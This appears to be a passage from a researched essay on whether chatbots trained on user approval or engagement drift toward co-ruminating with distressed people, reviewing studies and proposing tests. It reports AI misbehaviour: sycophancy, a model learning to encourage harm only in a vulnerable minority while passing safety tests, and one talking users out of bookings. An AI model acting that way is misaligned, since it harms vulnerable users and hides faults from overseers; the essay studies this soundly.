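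The clearest experiment on engagement is in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

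The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and one that combined the two. For thirty days, they compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
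| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The rule labels a reply good if the person keeps writing, and bad if it was one of the last one or two before they left. This matters for co-rumination because a reply that lets Hanna close the laptop and go to sleep would be labelled bad, while "What did she say then?" would be labelled good for keeping her writing.

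Irvine and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood, and their users were there for entertainment. They selected among replies without retraining the chatbot, which was far weaker than current models. Still, the experiment shows that a company can lengthen conversations by favoring replies that people answer.

It also shows that approval, length and return visits are different targets. Rewarding longer conversations lengthened them most but brought back the fewest people. When the researchers rewarded replies likely to get the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2 percent, which could be due to chance. About 84 percent of the ratings were already four stars, so they held little information.

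Companies that make general assistants may not use engagement in this way. OpenAI's account mentions that staff looked at usage patterns before a release, but it doesn't list conversation length among the rewards. There is therefore good evidence of training for approval, but the evidence of training for engagement applies mainly to apps whose makers want people to stay.

### Whether co-ruminative replies score well

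People do seem to prefer replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done. The models did so 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

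They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. The model endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what others had done. Those who got endorsement felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, about 75 percent of those who had met disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had met endorsement.

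Across the experiments, participants nevertheless rated the replies of the model that agreed with them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9 percent more. They were also about 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. In an experiment that used imagined conflicts, the researchers made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style did not significantly affect the quality ratings, but agreement did.

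Cheng and colleagues think this could become a loop, in which companies train models on users' immediate satisfaction, the models agree with users more, and people use the models more. They add that companies have little reason to stop it as long as agreement encourages people to use their products.

The experiments are good evidence that approval rewards endorsement, but weaker evidence that it rewards co-rumination. The participants discussed something they had done to someone else, whereas Hanna wants to know why someone did something to her. Friends can also co-ruminate while disagreeing. And the researchers compared endorsement with disapproval, leaving out neutral replies because people often took them as agreement. In Hanna's better midnight conversation, the assistant neither endorsed nor disapproved, saying only that it had heard one side. She might have rated that conversation as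 highly as the first, and she might have taken "I can't tell why she did it" as agreement.

The study closest to Hanna's situation found no such preference. Chi and colleagues' raters judged friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed more. The difference between the two average ratings was reliably smaller than half a point, the limit Chi and colleagues had set in advance for calling them equivalent.

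Chi and colleagues' results probably differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the replies they compared were more alike. Cheng and colleagues' models either endorsed or disapproved, while both of Chi and colleagues' styles were comforting, and the friend replies agreed only somewhat more often. Cheng and colleagues' participants were also judging replies to themselves, or to a person they imagined being, while Chi and colleagues' raters were judging replies to someone else's problem.

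Chi and colleagues' result changes what we can conclude from the drift argument. Ratings may neither reward nor punish a warm reply for agreeing a little too much. If so, training on those ratings would not push a model towards co-rumination, but it would not counteract other causes either.

### A toy case

Training for engagement could provide that push. Suppose a company is choosing between a friend-style and a therapist-style assistant, and it scores each conversation by its helpfulness rating plus 0.05 points per turn. The two ratings below are averages from Chi and colleagues' raters, on a scale from 0 to 4. All the other numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that friend-style conversations last longer.

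| | Friend style | Therapist style |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Turns | 12 | 7 |
| Bonus at 0.05 per turn | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rating plus bonus | 3.47 | 3.13 |
| Cost of extra distress the next week | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rating plus bonus, minus the cost | 2.97 | 3.13 |

The friend style scores 0.34 points higher, with 0.09 coming from the ratings and 0.25 from the extra turns. If the ratings gap had been reversed, the friend style would still have scored 0.16 points higher. The premise that co-ruminative replies would score well therefore doesn't require people to prefer them. It is enough that people don't mark them down and that the replies keep the conversation going.

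The order reverses once the company subtracts half a point for distress a week later, and any deduction above 0.34 would be enough. But a company can get ratings and turn counts from its own records, while it would have to ask people how they felt the next week. If closeness comes at once and brooding comes later, as may happen between friends, ratings and turn counts would reflect only the closeness.

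In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "proxy failure", in which a system improves on a stand-in measure while drifting away from the goal the measure stood for. They give sycophancy as an example. Raters, like other people, prefer information that fits their existing beliefs and enjoy agreement in the moment, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with people whether or not that helps them over time.

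### Staying with a chatbot and getting better

Trials of chatbots for depression offer some evidence on whether engagement tracks benefit. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 randomized trials with 2,220 participants. Depression averaged 0.46 standard deviations lower in people given a chatbot than in the comparison groups. The effect was not statistically significant, since the data were compatible with anything from a large benefit (1.02) to slight harm (0.10). The review also reports a p-value of .01, which doesn't fit that range.

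Two reviewers used published descriptions to rate each chatbot on features such as emotional responsiveness, meaning how well it adapted with empathetic replies. In trials of the more responsive chatbots, users had about three times the comparison groups' odds of completing the programme (odds ratio 3.03). If 70 percent of a comparison group finished, about 88 percent of the chatbot group would. In trials of the less responsive chatbots, the odds did not differ significantly (odds ratio 0.87).

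So people tended to stay with the more responsive chatbots, while the evidence that the chatbots relieved depression was weak. We would expect this if the drift argument were right, but we would also expect it from a small number of very different trials. The more responsive chatbots did not have worse results for symptoms. Their pooled benefit was 0.63 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.42 for the others.

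The self-disclosure result is closer to what a critic of co-rumination might predict. Chatbots that strongly encouraged people to talk about their experiences and feelings had a smaller benefit (0.28, not significant) than chatbots that did so less (0.52). But the ranges overlap heavily, and Huang, Li and colleagues call all these comparisons exploratory. The chatbots were also designed as treatments, with exercises and lessons, and many used scripts or older language software, so we can't infer from these results what a general assistant would do after training on turns.

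### Whether training spreads the habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on preferences makes agreement more common. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an idealized version of training, each possible reply's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(β × r), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

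In the toy case, all friend-style replies get one score and all therapist-style replies get another. Training then multiplies the odds of a friend-style reply by e^(β × the gap in score). This table gives the share of friend-style replies after training if the model began with half of each.

| What the score counts | Friend style's lead | Gentle training (β = 1) | Hard training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
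| Rating only | 0.09 | 52% | 71% |
| Rating and turns | 0.34 | 58% | 97% |
| Rating, turns and next-week distress | −0.16 | 46% | 17% |

Even a gap too small for raters to notice reliably can matter if the company trains hard on it. The effect also depends on how common friend-style replies are before training. If only 1 percent of replies were friend-style, hard training on the ratings alone would raise the share to about 2.4 percent. In Chi and colleagues' data, though, first replies to distressed posts already endorsed the writer fairly often, so training would have many such replies to reinforce.

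The scores come from raters' comparisons of replies. In the most common kind of reward model, if raters choose one reply over another 60 percent of the time, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues show that training begins to favour agreement when the agreeing reply scores higher on average, across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply.

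Training can therefore reduce agreement even if raters usually prefer it. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, raters choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time, a gap of 0.20 each. In the tenth, the agreeing reply is so bad that they choose it only 5 percent of the time, a gap of −2.94. The average gap is about −0.11, so gentle training would reduce agreement. This protection depends on raters strongly, not just mildly, disliking a few outrageous replies, which is worrying for co-rumination because its individual replies are rarely outrageous.

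The researchers tested how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

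So training increases agreement only where the reward favours it, and for most of these questions the reward favoured correcting the user. However, raters can look up the answer to a factual question but not why the girl left Hanna out, so they might prefer corrections less often when rating replies to her. Shapira and colleagues did not test messages like hers.

A habit learned in training can also appear in replies other than the ones people rated. Dohnány and colleagues describe a study in which training intended to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' false beliefs.

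### Training on a few users who reward the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already trained models directly on users' reactions, with another language model playing the users. In one set of conversations, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gives a thumbs-up if the chatbot encourages it. The starting model had gone through safety training and almost never encouraged users to give in. After a few rounds of training on the feedback, it did so regularly.

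They then made the feedback more realistic. Only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded proper advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 percent and proper advice to the rest. The researchers had described the 2 percent to the model as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which let it tell the groups apart, but the effect remained when they removed those hints. Other researchers' published tests for sycophancy and toxicity found almost nothing wrong.

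If something similar happened with co-rumination, the assistant would keep going over the same hurt with the few users who reward it, while a company looking at its average conversation could see an assistant that comforts people, offers another view and moves on. Those few users may also be the most vulnerable, because co-rumination seems most likely to harm young people already at risk of depression.

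This result may not apply directly to Hanna, because the users were simulated, the model was small, and encouraging drug use is a much cruder fault than asking for a story again. Each conversation in the therapy setting also had only one reply. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize for rewards over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly beyond what they had seen with one or two steps. So the experiment gives little reason to think that training would produce a long-term plan to keep Hanna talking, though a co-ruminative evening can happen without one if each reply invites her to continue.

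A later event supports a weaker version of the result. The next April, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's reward signals, and the model became more sycophantic. But ordinary users noticed the change within days, so it wasn't confined to a vulnerable few.

### What developers now do against it

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.

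In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with mental health experts to teach its model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care where appropriate. It made emotional reliance on AI one of its safety priorities and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. An addendum to the GPT-5 documentation describes new tests for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained the updated model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT.

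OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announces a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes that help the model notice danger that builds up gradually and might not be apparent from a single message.

Some of this would help Hanna. A reminder to take a break would interrupt her, as Ruth's brother did when he came in about the film, though she can turn it down as easily as the girls did. A model that discourages exclusive attachment may suggest that she ask Ruth about the guest list. A model that notices what builds up over time would also be well suited to spotting a story that keeps coming back.

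But most of these measures address crises and dependence, while Hanna isn't in danger and has a best friend. She could spend two and a half hours guessing who dislikes her without getting a reply that breaks a rule. The rules may cover more than OpenAI's public descriptions suggest, and other companies have their own. Still, a test for dangerous replies would miss an evening in which every reply is acceptable and only the repetition is a problem.

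Counter-training can also fail without anyone noticing. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into their training data, up to three-quarters of the total, harmful encouragement fell only a little, while scores on safety tests improved. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data, which often helped. In a ticket-booking task, however, the model trained on filtered data didn't learn to lie that a booking had succeeded, but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

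Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that this is the smallest change that prevents training from increasing such agreement. They didn't train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty in Hanna's case, the company would have to know that the girl doesn't hate her. It would also need software that reliably detects agreement, and gentle agreement is hard to detect.

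Current models' behaviour is the best evidence that something already limits the drift toward co-rumination. In its first replies to distressed posts, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly comforted people and offered another view, which a model would not do if training had made it a co-ruminator. Those replies don't show how it behaves after an hour of conversation.

### Lawsuits and tired users

Companies also have their own reasons to avoid harming people. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits about self-harm and delusions, and that it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had planned to do so the previous August, but many users wanted to keep the model.

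In this episode, fear of harm and lawsuits pushed one way and attached users pushed the other for about six months. Lawsuits are likely to follow the worst cases. A girl who sleeps badly because she stayed up until half past one going over a party is unlikely to sue anybody, so legal pressure does less to discourage ordinary co-rumination than to discourage replies that encourage self-harm.

Another objection is that co-rumination would be bad for business because users who feel worse after each conversation might tire of it and stop coming back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, and that the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Similarly, in Chai's results, the reward that most lengthened conversations did the least for retention.

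If that pattern holds, a company that rewards long sessions would favour the reply that keeps Hanna up, while one that rewards return visits might favour the reply that lets her go to bed. But the Zo study doesn't show whether long sessions wore people out. Some may have wanted only one long session to try something new. People who co-ruminate with friends often go back, perhaps because they feel relief without getting an answer, and Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return to the model that agreed with them. Rewarding return visits is therefore safer than rewarding length only if unresolved problems don't bring people back.

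### Tests that would decide it

The easiest test would adapt Shapira and colleagues' method. Researchers could take several hundred messages from people upset about something that nobody can check, and write two replies to each, equally warm and equally long. One would invite the person to go over the story again, guess at motives or dwell on the hurt. The other would validate the feeling and then ask for a new fact or offer another explanation. Researchers could score both sets of replies with publicly available reward models, and companies could do the same with the reward models they use. If the co-ruminative replies scored lower in nearly every comparison, training for approval would discourage co-rumination, and the argument that assistants would drift toward it would have to rest on engagement alone.

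To test whether training for engagement causes co-rumination, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different rewards. One copy would be trained on ratings alone, and the others on ratings plus one of length, return visits, or how people said they felt a week later. Each copy would then talk at length with people who have an ordinary upset, and coders could count its co-ruminative replies with an adapted version of Preddy's method. If co-rumination increased only in the copy trained on length, the length reward would be the likely cause, whereas an increase in every copy would suggest that the cause is the preferences people express on the spot.

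A company could learn much of this from its own records, without training a new model. It knows which replies users rewarded, how long they stayed and whether they came back with the same problem. It could also run earlier and later versions of its model on the same distressed messages and check whether invitations to repeat the story became more common as it gave users' feedback more weight. It would still have to ask users how they felt the following week, because that measure reverses the order in the toy case, and neither thumbs ratings nor the number of turns captures it.

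## What happens to people who take their distress to chatbots

Researchers have asked people how they felt after confiding in a chatbot, sometimes within minutes and sometimes up to a year later. The timing matters because friends who co-ruminate feel closer right away, while much of the suspected harm comes later, so an experiment that ends with the conversation would miss it. Longer studies could detect the harm, but in many of them people chose how much to use a chatbot. Distressed people have more reason to use one, just as they have more reason to talk to friends, and they might have had more symptoms later anyway.

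### Within minutes

Meilan Hu of Singapore Management University and her colleagues have run two experiments on venting to a chatbot. *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes the earlier one, in which 150 university students each vented twice about a recent irritation. They did this a week apart and in random order, once by writing for ten minutes and once by typing to a chatbot as if to a friend. They felt less angry and frustrated after the chatbot than after writing, but about equally sad, and no less lonely or better supported.

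In the later experiment, described in *Emotional support through AI* (2026), Hu, Ho and colleagues told some of their 279 participants that they were venting to an AI chatbot and led the others to believe that a person was replying. A chatbot wrote the replies to both groups, with slight edits for those who expected a human. Stress and loneliness fell, and feelings of support rose, by similar amounts in both groups.

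The two experiments seem to disagree about loneliness, but they made different comparisons. The earlier one compared a chatbot with writing, while the later one compared people before and after they vented. Any chance to complain might make people feel a little less lonely, and the later experiment had no group that did something else instead. In both, the researchers decided who would vent to what, so distressed people choosing chatbots can't explain the results.

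The chatbot's cheerfulness may explain some of the relief. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot about assigned topics, such as guilt, gratitude or a time when they felt depressed, and another 193 wrote about the same topics on their own. For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, and the gap was widest for the unpleasant topics. The two groups' opening messages were similar in length and tone, so the gap is less likely to come from differences between the people in each group.

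The chatbot partly matched each person's mood, but its tone was more positive than theirs in 90 percent of cases. When the topic was unpleasant, people's messages grew more positive as the conversation went on. Friends who dwell on bad feelings together would probably not cheer up like this. But these conversations lasted about five minutes, with about four messages from each side, while Hanna typed for two and a half hours.

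People's own choices can also make chatbots look better than they are. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a stranger about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people who told their stories, those who wanted an AI and got one found the conversation more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a stranger did. Those who wanted a person but got an AI did not find it significantly more empathetic or enjoyable.

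Another model rated the AI's replies as no more empathetic toward people who had chosen the AI than toward those who hadn't, so the difference seems to come from what people expected. If Hanna would rather have talked to Ruth, a survey of people who already like confiding in chatbots would overstate how much she would benefit from confiding in one.

Even so, after a five-minute conversation, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger.

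### One conversation about a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot designed to change how people see an event. It asks about the breakup, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and asks for the evidence for and against it. It then asks "what if" questions, helps the person put any new insight into words, and says goodbye. The session takes about 20 minutes.

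The researchers randomly assigned 254 American and British adults either to this conversation or to surveys alone. They measured distress with a questionnaire about the breakup. Both groups averaged about 35 points at the start. These are the average drops among the people who answered each time.

| Time since the session | Drop with the chatbot | Drop with surveys only | Gap in standard deviations |
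|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 0.70 |
| About 36 days | 9.84 | 7.26 | 0.26 |

The gap between the groups shrank because the people who only answered surveys kept recovering, so the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. About a third of participants did not answer after a week, with similar numbers in both groups. The breakups had happened about 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first days after a breakup.

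Because people were randomly assigned, the gap can't be explained by which distressed people chose to use a chatbot. But the study doesn't show that reframing caused the recovery, because people in the comparison group had nobody to tell. Chatbot users might have been helped by describing the breakup to something that replied kindly, or by seeing a score for their distress, which the comparison group didn't see. People who reported a sudden insight during the session improved more, and these insights statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. That fits the idea that cognitive support leads to recovery, but the analysis was exploratory.

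Menzel and colleagues' chatbot had a structure that general assistants lack. After each message, a second call to the model checked whether the person had named a belief, questioned it and reached a natural stopping point, and sessions ended after at most 18 turns. Menzel and colleagues separated validating from challenging because a model instructed to do both tends to fall back on validating. A general assistant might never challenge the person, and its conversations have no set turn limit.

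Having an AI reframe a problem also has a drawback. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people used an AI tool that rewrote their accounts of stressful events in a more hopeful way. Most felt less negative emotion afterwards, but they also felt that the new story was less authentic and less their own. So Hanna would probably do better with a question that lets her think of the swimming club herself.

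Menzel and colleagues call for a trial that compares their chatbot with one that only offers support. Such a trial would show whether validating and reframing chatbots have different effects after a month, but no researchers seem to have published one.

### Three and four weeks

The closest substitute is a small trial of 147 adults, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026). One group used a therapy chatbot that helped them find a small next step towards solving a problem. A second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The rest used no chatbot for support.

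After three weeks, depression had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot group did significantly better than the group without one on a second depression questionnaire, or on anxiety or well-being.

The ChatGPT group did better on the main measure than people who used nothing, which suggests that talking freely about one's troubles with an assistant doesn't quickly raise symptoms. The result may partly reflect people's hope of feeling better, since they knew which group they were in and some were recruited through a well-being app from the therapy chatbot's parent company. Nobody coded the conversations, so some may have gone over the same hurt repeatedly and others may have been about getting organised. Three weeks could also be too short for a brooding habit to form.

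A far larger trial points slightly the other way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. They also adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier for some people and more formal for others.

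People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics. The difference was 0.06 of a standard deviation on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the emotional group would have better emotional health than about 48 of every 100 people in the political group.

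The shortfall may not mean that the emotional talk did harm. Kirk and colleagues had another group talk to the AI only once, at the start of the month. People who discussed their feelings every weekday were no worse off than that group, while people who debated politics were better off. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Still, it suggests that daily emotional talk did little for people, and that they could have spent the time better.

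People's feelings about the AI were more like the human pattern. At first they liked the emotional conversations more than the political ones, but this preference faded, and over the month they rated the emotional conversations as less helpful. They still came to rely on the AI more, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. This measure of reliance included wishing they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who discussed emotional topics instead of politics, one additional person ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less.

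The friendlier versions of the model lifted people's mood more after each conversation, but this effect wore off too, and the friendlier versions made no difference to emotional health. Whether the model remembered earlier conversations made no difference either.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence on the chatbot and problematic use in the 28-day study with OpenAI. The topics the researchers assigned, personal or not, had no significant effect on any of these. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

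This is what we would expect if people who were already struggling turned to the chatbot more. But heavy use could still cause harm, since the assigned five minutes a day may be too little to hurt anyone.

Talking to a chatbot may also help less than talking to a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 new university students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around nine percent. The chatbot did no better than the journal. However, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment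 and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes, and this may have given them an advantage.

Li's co-author Elizabeth Dunn and other colleagues found that chatbots can help people talk to each other. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the experiment, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Hanna's better midnight conversation ends in the same way, with a plan for Monday.

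### A year, and large surveys

In the longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and between 26 and 30 percent at any one time had recently used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

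Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. This resembles the loop that Rose, Carlson and Waller found among girls. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

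Half of the loop is, by definition, distressed people choosing chatbots. That choice could also explain the other half, in which isolation follows chatbot use, if someone whose friendships were already falling apart turned to a chatbot first and noticed the isolation later. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their results concern loneliness and don't show whether anyone became depressed.

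The largest survey measured depression, but only once. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 20,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, in *JAMA Network Open*. According to Harvard Kennedy School, daily AI users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression, and those aged 45 to 65 had 50 percent higher odds. If 10 in 100 other people had at least moderate depression, about 13 in 100 daily users would.

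Depressed people might use AI more because they are lonely, awake at night or struggling at work, and any of these would produce the same figures. The survey also counted every kind of AI use, so someone who writes reports with an assistant all day counts as a daily user. Symptoms were highest among people who used AI for personal purposes, but this could mean either that personal use worsens symptoms or that people with worse symptoms are more likely to use AI this way.

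Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that among 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed, those more willing to tell the chatbots sensitive things had lower well-being. Heavy users with few friends and relatives to confide in also did worse, especially if they used the chatbots for companionship. Confiding in other people usually improves well-being. Chatbots may lack whatever makes confiding in a friend helpful, but people with painful secrets and nobody to tell are also likely to be unhappy before they start using a chatbot.

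*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what distressed people do with an assistant. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people, who also filled in a standard questionnaire about their depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. The table compares people below and above the questionnaire's threshold for moderate symptoms.

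| Average share of a person's conversations | Below the threshold (571 people) | At or above it (195 people) |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

People with more symptoms also had more months in which they kept returning to the topic of mental health. ChatGPT referred them to professional help in 16.9 percent of their health-related conversations, about the same as the 16.0 percent for other people. It agreed with them uncritically somewhat more often, but this difference did not hold up after the researchers controlled for topic, model and other factors.

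People with symptoms did bring their troubles to the assistant repeatedly, and often late at night. That matches the frequency part of co-rumination, but the software would need another label to detect rehashing, speculation or dwelling. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't tell whether ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms, since they measured symptoms only once, and insomnia could explain both the late nights and the low mood.

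### Hanna's age group

*AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that 19.2 percent of young Americans had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Use was higher among girls and young women than among boys and young men, and among 18- to 21-year-olds than among 12- to 14-year-olds. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12 percent of 1,060 teenagers surveyed had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily.

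Troubled adolescents also seem to prefer the kind of chatbot most likely to act like a friend. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot had more anxiety, more social isolation and worse relationships with family and peers. The link held after the researchers controlled for how much the adolescents already used ChatGPT or companion apps and for diagnoses such as depression and anxiety. It did not hold for depressive symptoms. If a survey finds that teenagers who use companion apps are unhappier, the result will therefore partly reflect which teenagers are drawn to those apps.

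The trials and the year-long study all followed adults, some of them students. Results from 38-year-olds may not carry over to Hanna.

### The missing study

No study seems to have measured how much people co-ruminate with an assistant and then followed their symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues already have most of what a first study would need. Researchers could code the conversations of their 766 participants with an adapted version of Preddy's method, then ask the same people about their symptoms again after six months. With that many people, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. The pooled correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms is slightly stronger than that, though it would probably be weaker in a follow-up.

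Researchers who study people's use of chatbots for distress should also ask about co-rumination with friends. If Hanna goes over a party with her friend Ruth until eleven and with an assistant until half past one, her symptoms next spring can't be attributed to the assistant alone.

Researchers would need a trial to show cause. As with friends, they would have to reduce the dwelling instead of adding to it, which they could do by changing how an ordinary assistant replies. They could randomly assign volunteers to one of four groups.

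| Group | What happens when Hanna starts the corridor story again |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | It replies as it normally would |
| Comfort only | It says that it still sounds painful, and asks nothing |
| Comfort, then another view | It says that she has told it this part, and asks who else wasn't invited |
| Diary | She writes the story down, and nothing replies |

All three assistants should be equally warm, so that any difference comes from how they handle the story. As Shi and colleagues did, the researchers should ask people which group they would prefer before assigning them, to find out whether those who want to confide in an AI respond differently from those who don't.

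The researchers would ask about mood and closeness to the assistant straight after a conversation, about brooding the next day, and about symptoms after one, three and six months. If the pattern seen between friends appears, people with the ordinary assistant will like it at least as much as the others like theirs, but will brood more the next day and have more symptoms months later. As in the Dutch school trial, the researchers would also need to see rehashing fall before symptoms did.

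To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. For a difference of 0.06, the size Kirk and colleagues found, they need about 4,400 in each, although controlling for symptoms at the start would reduce both numbers. A trial among adolescents with a family history of depression might need fewer people, since co-rumination with friends seems to affect them more, but clinicians would have to watch for anyone who got worse.

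Hanna could also spoil the experiment by switching to another assistant if the altered one won't discuss the corridor again, so the researchers would need her conversations from every assistant she uses. They would need to count her evenings with Ruth too, because an assistant that never dwells on the party could still leave her worse off if she stopped visiting her friend.
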